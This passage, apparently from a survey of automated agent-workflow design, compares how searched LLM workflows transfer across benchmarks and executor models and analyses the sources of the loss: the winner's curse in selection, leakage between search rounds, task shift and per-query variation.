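Hu and colleagues took the three best designs that Meta Agent Search had found on MGSM, a multilingual school maths benchmark, and ran them unchanged on seven other benchmarks. GPT-3.5 executed the designs throughout. The last row gives the scores from separate searches on three of the benchmarks.

| Design | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | ASDiv | DROP | MMLU | GPQA |
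|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on MGSM | 69.5 | 31.2 | 81.5 | 91.8 | 70.4 | 62.4 | 28.6 |
| Second best on MGSM | 64.5 | 30.1 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 70.4 | 67.0 | 28.7 |
| Third best on MGSM | 64.9 | 27.6 | 80.6 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 64.8 | 29.9 |
| Best hand-made design | 43.6 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Searched on this benchmark | – | – | – | – | 79.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |

On GSM8K, the top design beat the best hand-made one by 25.9 points, compared with 14.4 points on MGSM. But GSM8K is hardly an unseen task, because MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. GSM-Hard is also closely related, since it consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. On SVAMP and ASDiv, which contain school arithmetic from other sources, the top design led by about 3 points. That is within the margin of error, although the hand-made designs also left less room for improvement.

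The result on DROP, the reading benchmark, is the most informative one, because the available gain is large and the margin of error is under one point. The top design scored 70.4, so

$$R = \frac{70.4 - 65.8}{79.4 - 65.8} = \frac{4.6}{13.6} \approx 0.34.$$

About a third of the gain remained after the move from maths to reading. The third-best design kept slightly more, at 45%. Hu and colleagues call maths and reading dissimilar domains, but DROP, the reading test, also involves some arithmetic, so part of it suits a design made for maths.

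A developer with labelled DROP questions could also have got most of this benefit more simply, by optimising the prompt of a single agent. In the same paper, that approach scored 69.1 on DROP, 1.3 points below the transferred design.

The top design's gain did not carry over to MMLU or GPQA. On MMLU it scored 62.4 against 65.4 for plain chain-of-thought, a difference within the margin of error. The second-best design scored 67.0, slightly above every hand-made one. On GPQA, all three automated designs scored below the best hand-made design. Even searching directly on these two benchmarks gained only about as much as the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the loss was total or partial.

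Hu and colleagues conclude that the transferred designs outperform hand-made ones in reading and general knowledge, and match them in science. The claim holds for reading (DROP), but for general knowledge (MMLU) it holds for only one of the three designs, and a developer would not know in advance which one to deploy. The designs also came from an unusually successful search. When El and colleagues repeated the search on MGSM, its lead over the best hand-made design was under 3 points, so a typical run may produce a much smaller advantage to transfer.

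### Related and unrelated tasks side by side

HierFlow (Li et al.) tested three transfers between tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Two were between similar tasks, from competition maths (MATH) to school maths (GSM8K) and from one set of short programming problems (HumanEval) to another (MBPP). The third was from programming to reading (HotpotQA).

The comparison also includes three methods not yet described. AutoFlow searches over workflows written as programs in ordinary language. Flow breaks each query into subtasks and revises the breakdown as it works. DyFlow uses a designer trained in advance to build and adjust a workflow for each query. The brackets show the change compared with the same method set up for the target benchmark.

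| Method | MATH to GSM8K | HumanEval to MBPP | HumanEval to HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.5 (−1.9) | 65.4 (−2.6) | 62.8 (−3.9) |
| AutoFlow | 87.2 (−2.0) | 74.8 (−2.9) | 63.5 (−4.0) |
| AFlow | 89.4 (−1.8) | 78.9 (−2.3) | 66.6 (−3.5) |
| MaAS | 90.8 (−1.7) | 79.5 (−2.6) | 66.4 (−2.6) |
| DyFlow | 91.5 (0) | 78.9 (0) | 67.9 (0) |
| Flow | 88.5 (0) | 77.7 (0) | 67.6 (0) |
| HierFlow | 92.7 (0) | 82.4 (0) | 71.8 (0) |
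| *Single call* | 87.4 | 71.9 | 67.3 |
| *CoT-SC, five samples* | 87.9 | 73.6 | 68.5 |

HierFlow, Flow and DyFlow are not set up separately for each benchmark, so their scores here are the ones from the main comparison, and the zeros do not measure robustness. DyFlow's designer did learn from certain datasets, though, including MATH.

AFlow and MaAS lost about 2 points on the related tasks, GSM8K and MBPP, and about 3 on HotpotQA. CoT-SC was the best hand-made design, or tied for best, on all three targets. AFlow kept 46% of its gain over CoT-SC on GSM8K and 69% on MBPP, while MaAS kept 63% and 69%. Accuracy fell by more points between programming sets than between maths sets, but AFlow kept a larger share of its gain on programming because that gain was larger to begin with.

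On HotpotQA, AFlow and MaAS both scored below CoT-SC and slightly below a single model call. A developer who reused either would have paid for several calls per question without getting more answers right.

In this comparison, ADAS scored below a single call on all three targets, even when the search ran on the target itself. Its losses of 1.9, 2.6 and 3.9 points show that transferring a design can make it worse, but they are not evidence of how well a successful ADAS design would transfer.

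Li and colleagues are promoting a rival method, whose main claimed advantage is that it needs no search in advance, and they ran all the baselines themselves. Even so, their results are fairly favourable to frozen designs on related tasks. The workflow AFlow found on MATH beat CoT-SC on GSM8K by 1.5 points, and the one it found on HumanEval beat CoT-SC on MBPP by 5.3 points. However, Li and colleagues tested maths transfer only from harder problems to easier ones.

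### Procedures learned in one line of work and used in another

Two studies from 2026 cover tasks closer to office work. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a method that turns records of an agent's earlier runs into reusable artifacts. It tests the method on SkillFlow, a set of 166 tasks in five domains (finance, operations, healthcare, governance and data processing). The agent learned artifacts in one domain and then used them in another without further changes.

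Artifacts learned in the same domain raised the success rate by an average of 14.2 points over the baseline for that domain. Artifacts from other domains raised it by 7.0 points, about half as much. The success rate improved for every combination of source and target domain.

SkillFlow is a favourable setting for transfer because its related tasks share a workflow structure and differ in domain-specific details. It also has only 166 tasks in five domains, so a gain of 7 points is two or three tasks per domain, and the surviving records don't allow a significance test for any single combination. The result therefore supports only a rough figure of one half.

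*WISE-Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for customer-service agents that look up workflows recorded from past conversations. The agents did clearly worse with workflows only from other tasks than with workflows from the same task. With only workflows from other tasks, they still beat several other methods, including Reflexion, in which an agent writes itself notes about its failures. This test is easier than reusing one frozen design for every situation, because the agent can retrieve a different workflow for each.

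### A trained designer on new benchmarks

A developer can also freeze a trained model that designs a workflow for each query, instead of freezing a single workflow. *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to build each workflow one edit at a time. An edit can add, delete or replace an operator, or write its prompt. After each edit, the system checks the workflow and returns feedback, including errors and suggested repairs. Reinforcement learning rewards workflows that pass a structural check and lead to a correct answer.

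The designer was trained on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, MBPP, and the reading tests HotpotQA and SQuAD v2. It was then tested on six others, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. Each test had 128 questions, except AIME 2025, which had 30. The two question-answering scores count only exact matches with the reference answer.

| New benchmark | Single call | FlowSteer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
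| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.1 | 79.7 | 8.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (search queries) | 39.8 | 54.7 | 14.9 |
| MathQA (maths word problems) | 79.7 | 88.7 | 9.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 10.0 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| APPS (programming) | 40.6 | 49.2 | 8.6 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 45.3 | 58.6 | 13.3 |

The average gain over a single call was 11.8 points on the new benchmarks, about 72% of the 16.4-point gain on the six used in training. This ratio is not the same as $R$, because nobody trained a designer on the new benchmarks and different benchmarks leave different amounts of room for improvement.

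Some of the gain could come from the operators rather than from training, because one of them writes and runs Python code, which a single call cannot do. Results from an untrained version of the system separate the two effects. On the four new maths and coding benchmarks, a single call averaged 43.9%, the untrained version 47.0% and the trained version 55.8%. Roughly three quarters of the gain there came from training on other benchmarks, which is good evidence that skill at designing workflows carries over to new tasks.

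The gain on general-knowledge questions looks more superficial. On TriviaQA, exact matches rose by 8.6 points, but the more lenient F1 score rose by only 2.7. The designer's instructions require every workflow to end with a step that extracts a short answer, so much of the improvement probably came from trimming answers that were already right.

In the same study, training a model to answer the questions itself transferred badly. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 75.6% to 81.5% on the maths and coding benchmarks used in training, but lowered it from 41.5% to 35.3% on the new ones. Training only the designer, not the executor, avoided this loss. However, all six new benchmarks cover question answering, maths or programming, like the six used in training, so they test transfer between related tasks, not a shift as large as from programming to reading.

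### The same design with a different model

Hu and colleagues also tested three designs on new executors. The search had found these designs on ARC, the set of grid puzzles, with GPT-3.5 as the executor. In this test, the paper labels GPT-4o as GPT-4.

| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first with GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Ranked second | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
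| Ranked third | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |
| Best hand-made design | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

The ranking reversed on all three new models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the design originally ranked first scored 38.7%, slightly below self-refinement at 39.3%, while the design originally ranked third scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 48.3% result and conclude that the designs beat hand-made ones by a substantial gap on every model. A developer who transferred only the design originally ranked first would have seen a clear gain with GPT-4o but none with either Claude model.

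With GPT-3.5, the three designs scored within one point of each other, and each score had a margin of error of almost 4 points, so their order was close to arbitrary. Such small differences provide almost no information about which design will be best on another model.

The designs were chosen by their accuracy on the test puzzles, which probably inflated the GPT-3.5 scores. This may also have inflated the new models' scores, because those models were apparently tested on the same puzzles, and a design that happened to suit them could keep part of its advantage whichever model runs it. Fresh puzzles would have better tested both the designs and how well they transfer to new models.

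#### AFlow's workflows on four models

AFlow (Zhang et al.) searched for a HumanEval workflow twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the executor and once with DeepSeek-V2.5, then ran both workflows on four models.

| Executor | Best hand-made design | Workflow found with GPT-4o-mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
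| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Moving the DeepSeek workflow to GPT-4o-mini lost the entire gain over CoT-SC. It scored 90.8%, compared with 94.7% for the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini and 91.6% for CoT-SC, so $R$ is about −0.26. When moved to DeepSeek-V2.5, the GPT-4o-mini workflow kept 83% of the gain available with that model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows to do their best. The evidence is thin because the test set has only 131 problems. The two workflows differ by five problems (3.9 points) with GPT-4o-mini and by one problem with each of the other three models. The workflow found with GPT-4o-mini was ahead on three of the four models, so it may just be slightly better overall. Repeating each search several times would show whether matching the workflow to the model matters.

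Both workflows beat the best hand-made design by one or two HumanEval problems when run with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which neither search had used. These models could already solve nearly all of HumanEval, so a large gain or loss couldn't show up on it.

#### Workflows that call real tools

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its method extracts the most common pattern from logs of tool calls that solved earlier requests, then improves it with a tree search. The resulting workflow fixes the order of the steps but leaves the executor to pick a specific tool and its inputs at each step.

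A workflow for financial queries was built with GPT-4o-mini as the executor, then tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-32B in its place. A separate test kept GPT-4o-mini but replaced all 341 tools with others that do similar jobs. The answer score is a language model's rating of the final answer, from 0 to 1. Tool correctness measures how closely the sequence of tool calls matches a reference log. ReAct is the single-agent baseline.

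| Measure and method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score, ReAct | 0.611 | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.605 |
| Answer score, AFlow | 0.618 | 0.516 | 0.464 | 0.587 |
| Answer score, FlowScout | 0.735 | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| Tool correctness, ReAct | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.391 | 0.457 |
| Tool correctness, FlowScout | 0.658 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.566 |

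FlowScout kept about 98% of its answer score with both new models, while AFlow kept 83% and 75%. AFlow was at a disadvantage because its workflows in this test contained only model calls and could not use the tools.

The 98% figure is not a share of the gain, and it may make the transfer look better than it was. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. In FlowSteer's tests on twelve benchmarks, a single call averaged 72.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 58.3% with GPT-4o-mini. A workflow designed for DeepSeek-V3.2 might have scored well above 0.735, but Hao and colleagues did not run that search.

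Tool correctness fell further, to 84% of its original value with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 89% with Qwen3-32B. ReAct's tool calls became more accurate with DeepSeek-V3.2, so FlowScout's lead on this measure shrank from 0.147 to less than 0.01. The real loss is probably between the losses on tool correctness and the answer score. Tool correctness penalises valid sequences of calls that differ from the reference log, while the answer score includes ratings for relevance and clarity, which can be high even if some of the answer's facts are wrong.

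Replacing the tools with others from the same domain hurt answer scores more than replacing the model did. FlowScout kept 92% of its answer score, while ReAct, which had no workflow to transfer, kept 99%. FlowScout's lead over ReAct shrank by a little under half, from 0.124 to 0.070.

#### Letting the designer adapt to the new model

FlowSteer's designer builds a new workflow for each query and gets feedback from the current executor as it builds. FlowSteer trains three versions of the designer, each with a different executor, and tests every version with several executors. The table shows averages over the twelve benchmarks for the three executors used in training.

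| Designer trained with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No designer, single call* | 72.9 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 92.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.6 | 87.2 | 80.6 |

For each executor, the designer trained with that model did best. Designers trained with another model achieved 65% to 97% of that designer's gain over a single call, averaging 83%. They lost least when moved to GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the three models. The largest loss came from moving the designer trained with GPT-OSS-120B to Claude Opus 4.5.

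These shares are not directly comparable with AFlow's, because the baseline here is a single call instead of the best hand-made design. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the robustness came from adapting the workflow to the executor. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues would have had to run the workflows built for one model unchanged on another.

### How the loss depends on what is new

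Designs typically lose a third to a half of their gain on a related task. AFlow and MaAS kept between 46% and 69% of theirs in the HierFlow comparison, and AutoRefine kept about half across domains whose tasks had similar structures. AFlow and MaAS lost only 2 or 3 points, mainly because they had gained less than 10 points over CoT-SC before the move.

It is safest to assume that a design loses its entire advantage over the best hand-made one when it is used on a different kind of task. Designs moved from programming to HotpotQA, and from school maths to GPQA, did no better than the best hand-made design and often slightly worse. The main exception is DROP, where about a third of the gain remained, but DROP involves some arithmetic, as does the benchmark the design came from.

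The accuracy lost when the model changes varies widely. AFlow's workflows kept between none and 83% of their gain, on a test where the difference was five problems. A good design usually remained usable with a new executor, but it did not reliably keep its rank among other designs. In two of Hu and colleagues' three tests, the top design fell behind a simple hand-made one.

Searching again on GSM8K would raise accuracy by 1.8 points over the workflow AFlow found on MATH, or about one more correct answer in every 55 queries. On HotpotQA, a developer using the workflow AFlow found on HumanEval could gain 1.9 points without any search by switching to CoT-SC.

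## Why a design chosen on one validation set can fail elsewhere

On HotpotQA, the workflow that AFlow found for programming problems did worse than a simple vote, but the score alone isn't enough to determine why. The search may have had too few examples to distinguish a good workflow from a lucky one, in which case the remedy is more programming examples. Reading questions may need a different workflow, in which case the search needs examples of those questions. Or reading questions may differ so much from one another that no single workflow suits them all, in which case the remedy is a system that adapts to each query.

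Let $a(W)$ be the true accuracy of design $W$ on the new task, averaged over all the queries it could contain. Let $\hat{W}$ be the design that the search chose, $W_{\text{old}}$ the design that is truly best on the old task, and $W_{\text{new}}$ the one that is truly best on the new task. Finally, let $a_{\text{ideal}}$ be the accuracy of a system that picks, for every query, the design most likely to answer it correctly. The shortfall is then

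$$a_{\text{ideal}} - a(\hat{W}) = \underbrace{a(W_{\text{old}}) - a(\hat{W})}_{\text{selection error}} + \underbrace{a(W_{\text{new}}) - a(W_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change of task}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{ideal}} - a(W_{\text{new}})}_{\text{variety of queries}}.$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Selection error can be negative, unlike change of task and variety of queries, because a search may pick the wrong design for the old task that happens to suit the new task better.

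### Choosing among designs on few questions

Suppose a search produces 20 designs, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on 20 questions. The standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 20} \approx 0.11$, or 11 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner scores about 80%. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points and the winner scores about 69%. In both cases, the winner's true accuracy on new questions of the same kind is still 60%.

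The design with the highest validation score may owe part of that score to chance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If every candidate would get 60% on new tasks, but one appears 20 points better on the validation set, the developer loses no accuracy by choosing it. However, they may deploy a more expensive workflow for a gain that doesn't exist.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models the case where designs differ in true accuracy. If true accuracies vary between designs with standard deviation $s$, and the random errors in the scores have standard deviation $e$, only a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's measured lead over the average design is real. The table applies this formula to 20 designs with an average accuracy of 60% and $s$ = 5 points.

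| Points above the average design | 20 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead | 22.5 | 13.1 |
| Winner's real lead | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Real lead of the best design | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Accuracy lost by choosing the wrong design | 5.5 | 2.7 |

These figures assume independent errors, but in a real search every design answers the same questions, so an easy sample raises all 20 scores together without changing their ranking. Only errors that differ between designs can lift the winner above the rest. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the winner of 20 equally good designs would appear to score about 74%. The 80% is therefore an upper bound on the winner's average score over many samples, although an unusually easy sample can still produce a higher score.

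The searches in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* score 20 workflows on 20 fixed puzzles, much like this example. Reusing the puzzles cancels sampling noise when comparing workflows, as the paper argues, but only the noise that the workflows share. If the 20 puzzles happen to suit one kind of workflow, that kind keeps its advantage in every round.

Running each question several times, as AFlow does, removes only part of the noise. If a design answers question $q$ correctly with probability $p_q$, the variance of its average score over $n$ questions with $r$ runs each is

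$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_q(1-p_q)]}{r}\right).$$

More runs shrink the second term but leave the first, which comes from the choice of questions.

#### How large the error is in practice

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping a rewrite only if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on 600 questions that the search never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for TREC, which involves sorting questions by type. The smaller model's real gain there rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference to the quality of the instructions.

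In another of Hu and Tang's tests, a newer model started with instructions that were already good. When the search used 16 questions, the reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on fresh questions. Doing this with 64 questions removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They tested only instructions for a single model, but the statistics apply equally to topologies and code.

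El and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search itself, using 128 validation questions. On MMLU, the chosen design scored 74.7% during the search and 66.2% on the test questions. Picking the top scorer among 30 equally good designs with independent errors could produce a gap of 8 to 9 points by luck alone. But these designs differed in quality and were scored on the same questions, which reduces the effect of luck, so the validation questions were probably also easier than the test questions. On DROP, the two scores were nearly equal (71.4% and 71.9%).

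A search can pick a good design even when its validation score is inflated. Wang and colleagues tested the five AFlow workflows with the highest validation scores. On DROP, HumanEval and GSM8K, their average test score was within about a point of the top workflow's, so picking the wrong one of the five would usually have made little difference. On MATH, their average was 3 points below the top workflow's.

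Researchers ran into a similar problem with neural architecture search, which automates the layout of neural networks. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that drawing layouts at random and stopping weak ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two benchmarks. When good layouts are common and scores are noisy, following the scores has little advantage over sampling at random. El and colleagues' finding that the meta-agent did better without its earlier designs fits this pattern.

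Random search doesn't always do so well. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write machine-learning programs for data-science competitions. After 72 hours, agents that built on earlier programs reached the 76th percentile of the leaderboards on average, while agents that started afresh each time reached the 65th. Comparing a search algorithm with random sampling on the same budget is an easy way to find out whether the algorithm contributes anything.

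### Leakage between rounds of one search

The example with 20 designs assumes that nobody used the validation questions to write the designs. But the meta-agent reads earlier scores, so information about those questions leaks into later designs. The inflation can then exceed the example's upper bound.

If a developer fixes $k$ designs in advance and scores them on $n$ questions, the largest error in their scores grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If each design depends on earlier scores, that error can grow much faster, with $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, showed how to slow this growth by adding noise to the scores and revealing less of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. AFlow and Meta Agent Search give the meta-agent the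 scores without any such protection.

An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on testing computer-using agents, shows how far leakage can go even when the meta-agent sees only a score. A coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's result on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could revise its method after seeing the prediction error on six known models. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the search never used, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Only one model was held out, but the search had clearly overfitted to the other six.

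A meta-agent that sees the questions and answers can also learn shortcuts. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied searches over harnesses, which are the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. One benchmark, LiveMath, consisted of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used in the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times, and all three search methods learned to pick it.

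Testing on fresh questions did not expose the shortcut, because the test set contained the same pattern. One small model with its new harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing the final harness on a separate validation set improved test results in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in 6.

Ding and colleagues attribute an average of 54% of the gains to overfitting and another 14% to extra computation. The share due to overfitting was above 80% on LiveMath and on ALFWorld, the household simulation, but only about 5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Two of the SWE-bench harnesses gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search set with no detected overfitting, yet did worse than the original harness on new bugs. Selection error is a likely reason. The percentages are consistent with a search set of 48 bugs, which would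 make the gains only four and six bugs, and the significance test did not account for each harness being the best of many candidates.

Reusing a validation set does less damage when the set is large or its answers stay hidden. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images to compare with the original 50,000, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models kept almost the same ranking, which suggests that the new images were harder and that years of reuse had done little harm.

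Hambardzumyan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their competition agents, which stopped improving when they scored their own programs on changing samples of the data. The agents kept improving when the system fixed the samples, hid the answers and did the scoring itself. Choosing the final program by its search score then worked almost as well as choosing it on separate data, so the earlier stall came mainly from noisy scoring. AFlow's meta-agent has more opportunity to memorise, because it sees some of the expected answers.

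### When the new task needs a different design

Even a perfect choice on the old task can be the wrong one on the new task. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave the standard bound on how bad the result can be. If $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(W)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(W)$ are a design's error rates on the two tasks, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(W) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(W) + D + \lambda.$$

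The distance $D$ is based on the share of queries on which two designs give different answers. It is the largest change in this share between the two tasks, over all pairs of designs. The last term, $\lambda = \min_V\left[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(V) + \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(V)\right]$, is the lowest combined error that any single design achieves on the two tasks, so it is large if no design does well on both.

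The proof takes three steps. Let $V$ be that best joint design.

1. On a new query, $W$ can be wrong only if $V$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(W)$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(V)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the new task.
2. That rate is at most $D$ higher than their rate of disagreement on the old task.
3. On an old query, they can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the old rate is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(W) + \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(V)$.

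Ben-David and colleagues proved the bound for yes-or-no classifiers. The same proof steps work for a finite list of designs whose answers are numbers or letters, but not for code or free text, where two different answers can both be right.

The bound is also loose. Suppose a design has 20% errors on the old task, $D$ is 30 points, and the design with the lowest combined error has 10% errors on the old task and 15% on the new one. The bound guarantees only that the first design's error rate on the new task is at most 75%. For a search over all programs, the bound guarantees nothing, because some pairs of programs agree on every maths problem and disagree on every reading question, which makes $D$ 100 points. The bound is more informative when applied only to the 20 or 30 designs that a search actually tried. A developer can estimate $D$ for those designs without labels by running them on queries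 from both tasks, but estimating $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the new task.

A simpler inequality applies directly to the choice between designs. The accuracy of a design $W$ on the new task equals its accuracy on the old task, plus a shift $b$ that is the same for every design, plus a remainder $\delta(W)$. Using the old task's best design on the new task therefore loses at most $2\max_W|\delta(W)|$ in accuracy compared with the new task's best design. This bound doesn't depend on $b$, so the old choice can still be right even if the new task is much harder. It can be wrong only if accuracy changes by different amounts for different designs.

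Three kinds of mismatch would affect some designs much more than others:

- **A tester with nothing to run.** AFlow's MBPP workflow relies on a test step. For a question about a contract there is no program to run, so the step either crashes or asks a model to imagine a test result.
- **A vote over free text.** Suppose three of five samples give the right date as "3 May 2021", "May 3, 2021" and "03/05/2021", while the other two both give "4 May 2021". A program that counts identical strings returns the wrong date.
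- **A format that the new grader rejects.** A maths workflow that ends by extracting a bare number gets no credit if the new grader expects the letter of a multiple-choice option, even when all its reasoning is right.

A few labelled queries are enough to notice the format problem, and rewriting the last step fixes it, which is why SWIFT includes output contracts. Fixing the tester requires a different structure, or at least a branch that skips the tester.

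Developers can also use the search itself to prepare for a change of task. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a search that draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different domains, so every edit has to work for all five. Such a search may reject an edit that helps a lot with code but slightly hurts reading.

### When no single design suits every query

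Suppose 60% of a task's queries ask for calculations and 40% ask for facts from documents. One design writes and runs code, and the other searches the documents. The table shows each design's accuracy in percent.

| System | Calculations | Facts | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code design for everything | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Search design for everything | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| Perfect selector | 90 | 80 | 86 |
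| Selector that is right 80% of the time | 82 | 72 | 78 |

The best fixed design, the code design, scores 16 points lower than using the right design for each type of query, and more validation data will not close this gap. A selector that identifies the query type correctly 80% of the time closes half of it. A selector with 60% accuracy scores 70%, the same as the code design, and choosing by coin toss scores 66%.

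If the mix changes to 20% calculations and 80% facts, the code design drops to 50% and the search design rises to 74%, while the perfect selector gets 82%. A developer who keeps the code design loses 24 points because the task changed and another 8 because no single design is best for every query. If noise had led the automated design process to choose the search design on the old mix by mistake, the selection error would be −24 points, which would cancel the loss from the change of task.

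Researchers often estimate how well a selector could perform from the designs' coverage, the share of queries that at least one design answers correctly. This estimate is too high because coverage also counts lucky answers. If the two designs succeed independently within each type of query, their coverage on the original mix is 92%, but the perfect selector scores only 86%.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same workflow five times to separate the benefit of using different workflows from that of repeated runs. AFlow's best workflow solved 82.9% of the MATH test problems. Five runs of it covered 83.4%, while the five best workflows together covered 87.0%, so most of the extra coverage came from differences between workflows. On DROP, repeated runs accounted for more than half of the 3.6 points of extra coverage. On HumanEval and GSM8K, five workflows added less than a point. These benchmarks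 contain fairly uniform queries, so a selector could help more with a mixed stream of customer requests.

*FlowBank* (2026) points out that searches such as AFlow's optimise each workflow's own accuracy, which is a poor way to build a pool with high coverage. In the example, a second code design that scored 69% would look better than the search design at 62%, but adding it to the pool would help a selector very little.

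Real selectors also miss correct answers that are available. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) covers tasks where the answer is itself a workflow and the system picks one of many candidates by vote. It reports 289 cases in which a correct candidate existed but the system picked another. In 265 of them the correct candidate lost the vote outright, and in the other 24 it tied but was not picked. In the main experiments, the best correct candidate ranked second in 58% of the outright losses.

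### Which causes experiments have isolated

The evidence is strongest for inflated validation scores. Hu and Tang found less inflation when they used more questions for selection. They kept the model's feedback separate from those questions, so the reduction must come from better measurement. The evidence for selection error in multi-agent designs is only indirect, such as the gaps between search and test scores in El and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues partly isolated the effect of query variety, but only for one search method and four benchmarks.

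Researchers mostly infer the effect of a change of task from transfer tests, which mix it with selection error. When the HumanEval workflow scored 3.5 points below one searched on HotpotQA, part of the difference may have come from an unlucky choice in either search. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes closer to separating the two effects. An optimiser improved a harness on three system-optimisation tasks, raising the average score on them by 0.12. The gain was 0.06 on other tasks in the same family, and there was no clear gain on unrelated families. The smaller gain within the family probably reflects the small number of tasks in the search, and the further drop on unrelated families probably reflects the change of task. With only three tasks in the search, though, the rest of the family may also have been quite different from them.

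A cleaner experiment would repeat the search on two tasks, using a different validation sample each time, then test every resulting design on large fresh samples from both tasks, running each query several times. AFlow's search on MATH cost $22.50, so at that price ten searches on each task would cost about $450 before testing.

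## Does the best structure depend on the query or on the task?

Designing a structure for each query is worthwhile only if the best structure changes from query to query. If it changes only between kinds of task, a developer can choose one design for each kind and keep it fixed.

Wang and colleagues tested this most directly in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*. They compared AFlow's frozen workflows with ScoreFlow, which trains a language model to write a workflow for every query. ScoreFlow's model learns from comparisons between high-scoring and low-scoring workflows. Both methods used Qwen-Plus as the executor.

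### One workflow, five workflows or a new one each time

The table gives the results in percent. Coverage is the share of test queries that at least one of five attempts answers correctly.

| Benchmark | Best AFlow workflow | Same workflow run five times, coverage | Five best workflows, average accuracy | Five best workflows, coverage | ScoreFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
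| HumanEval | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.4 |

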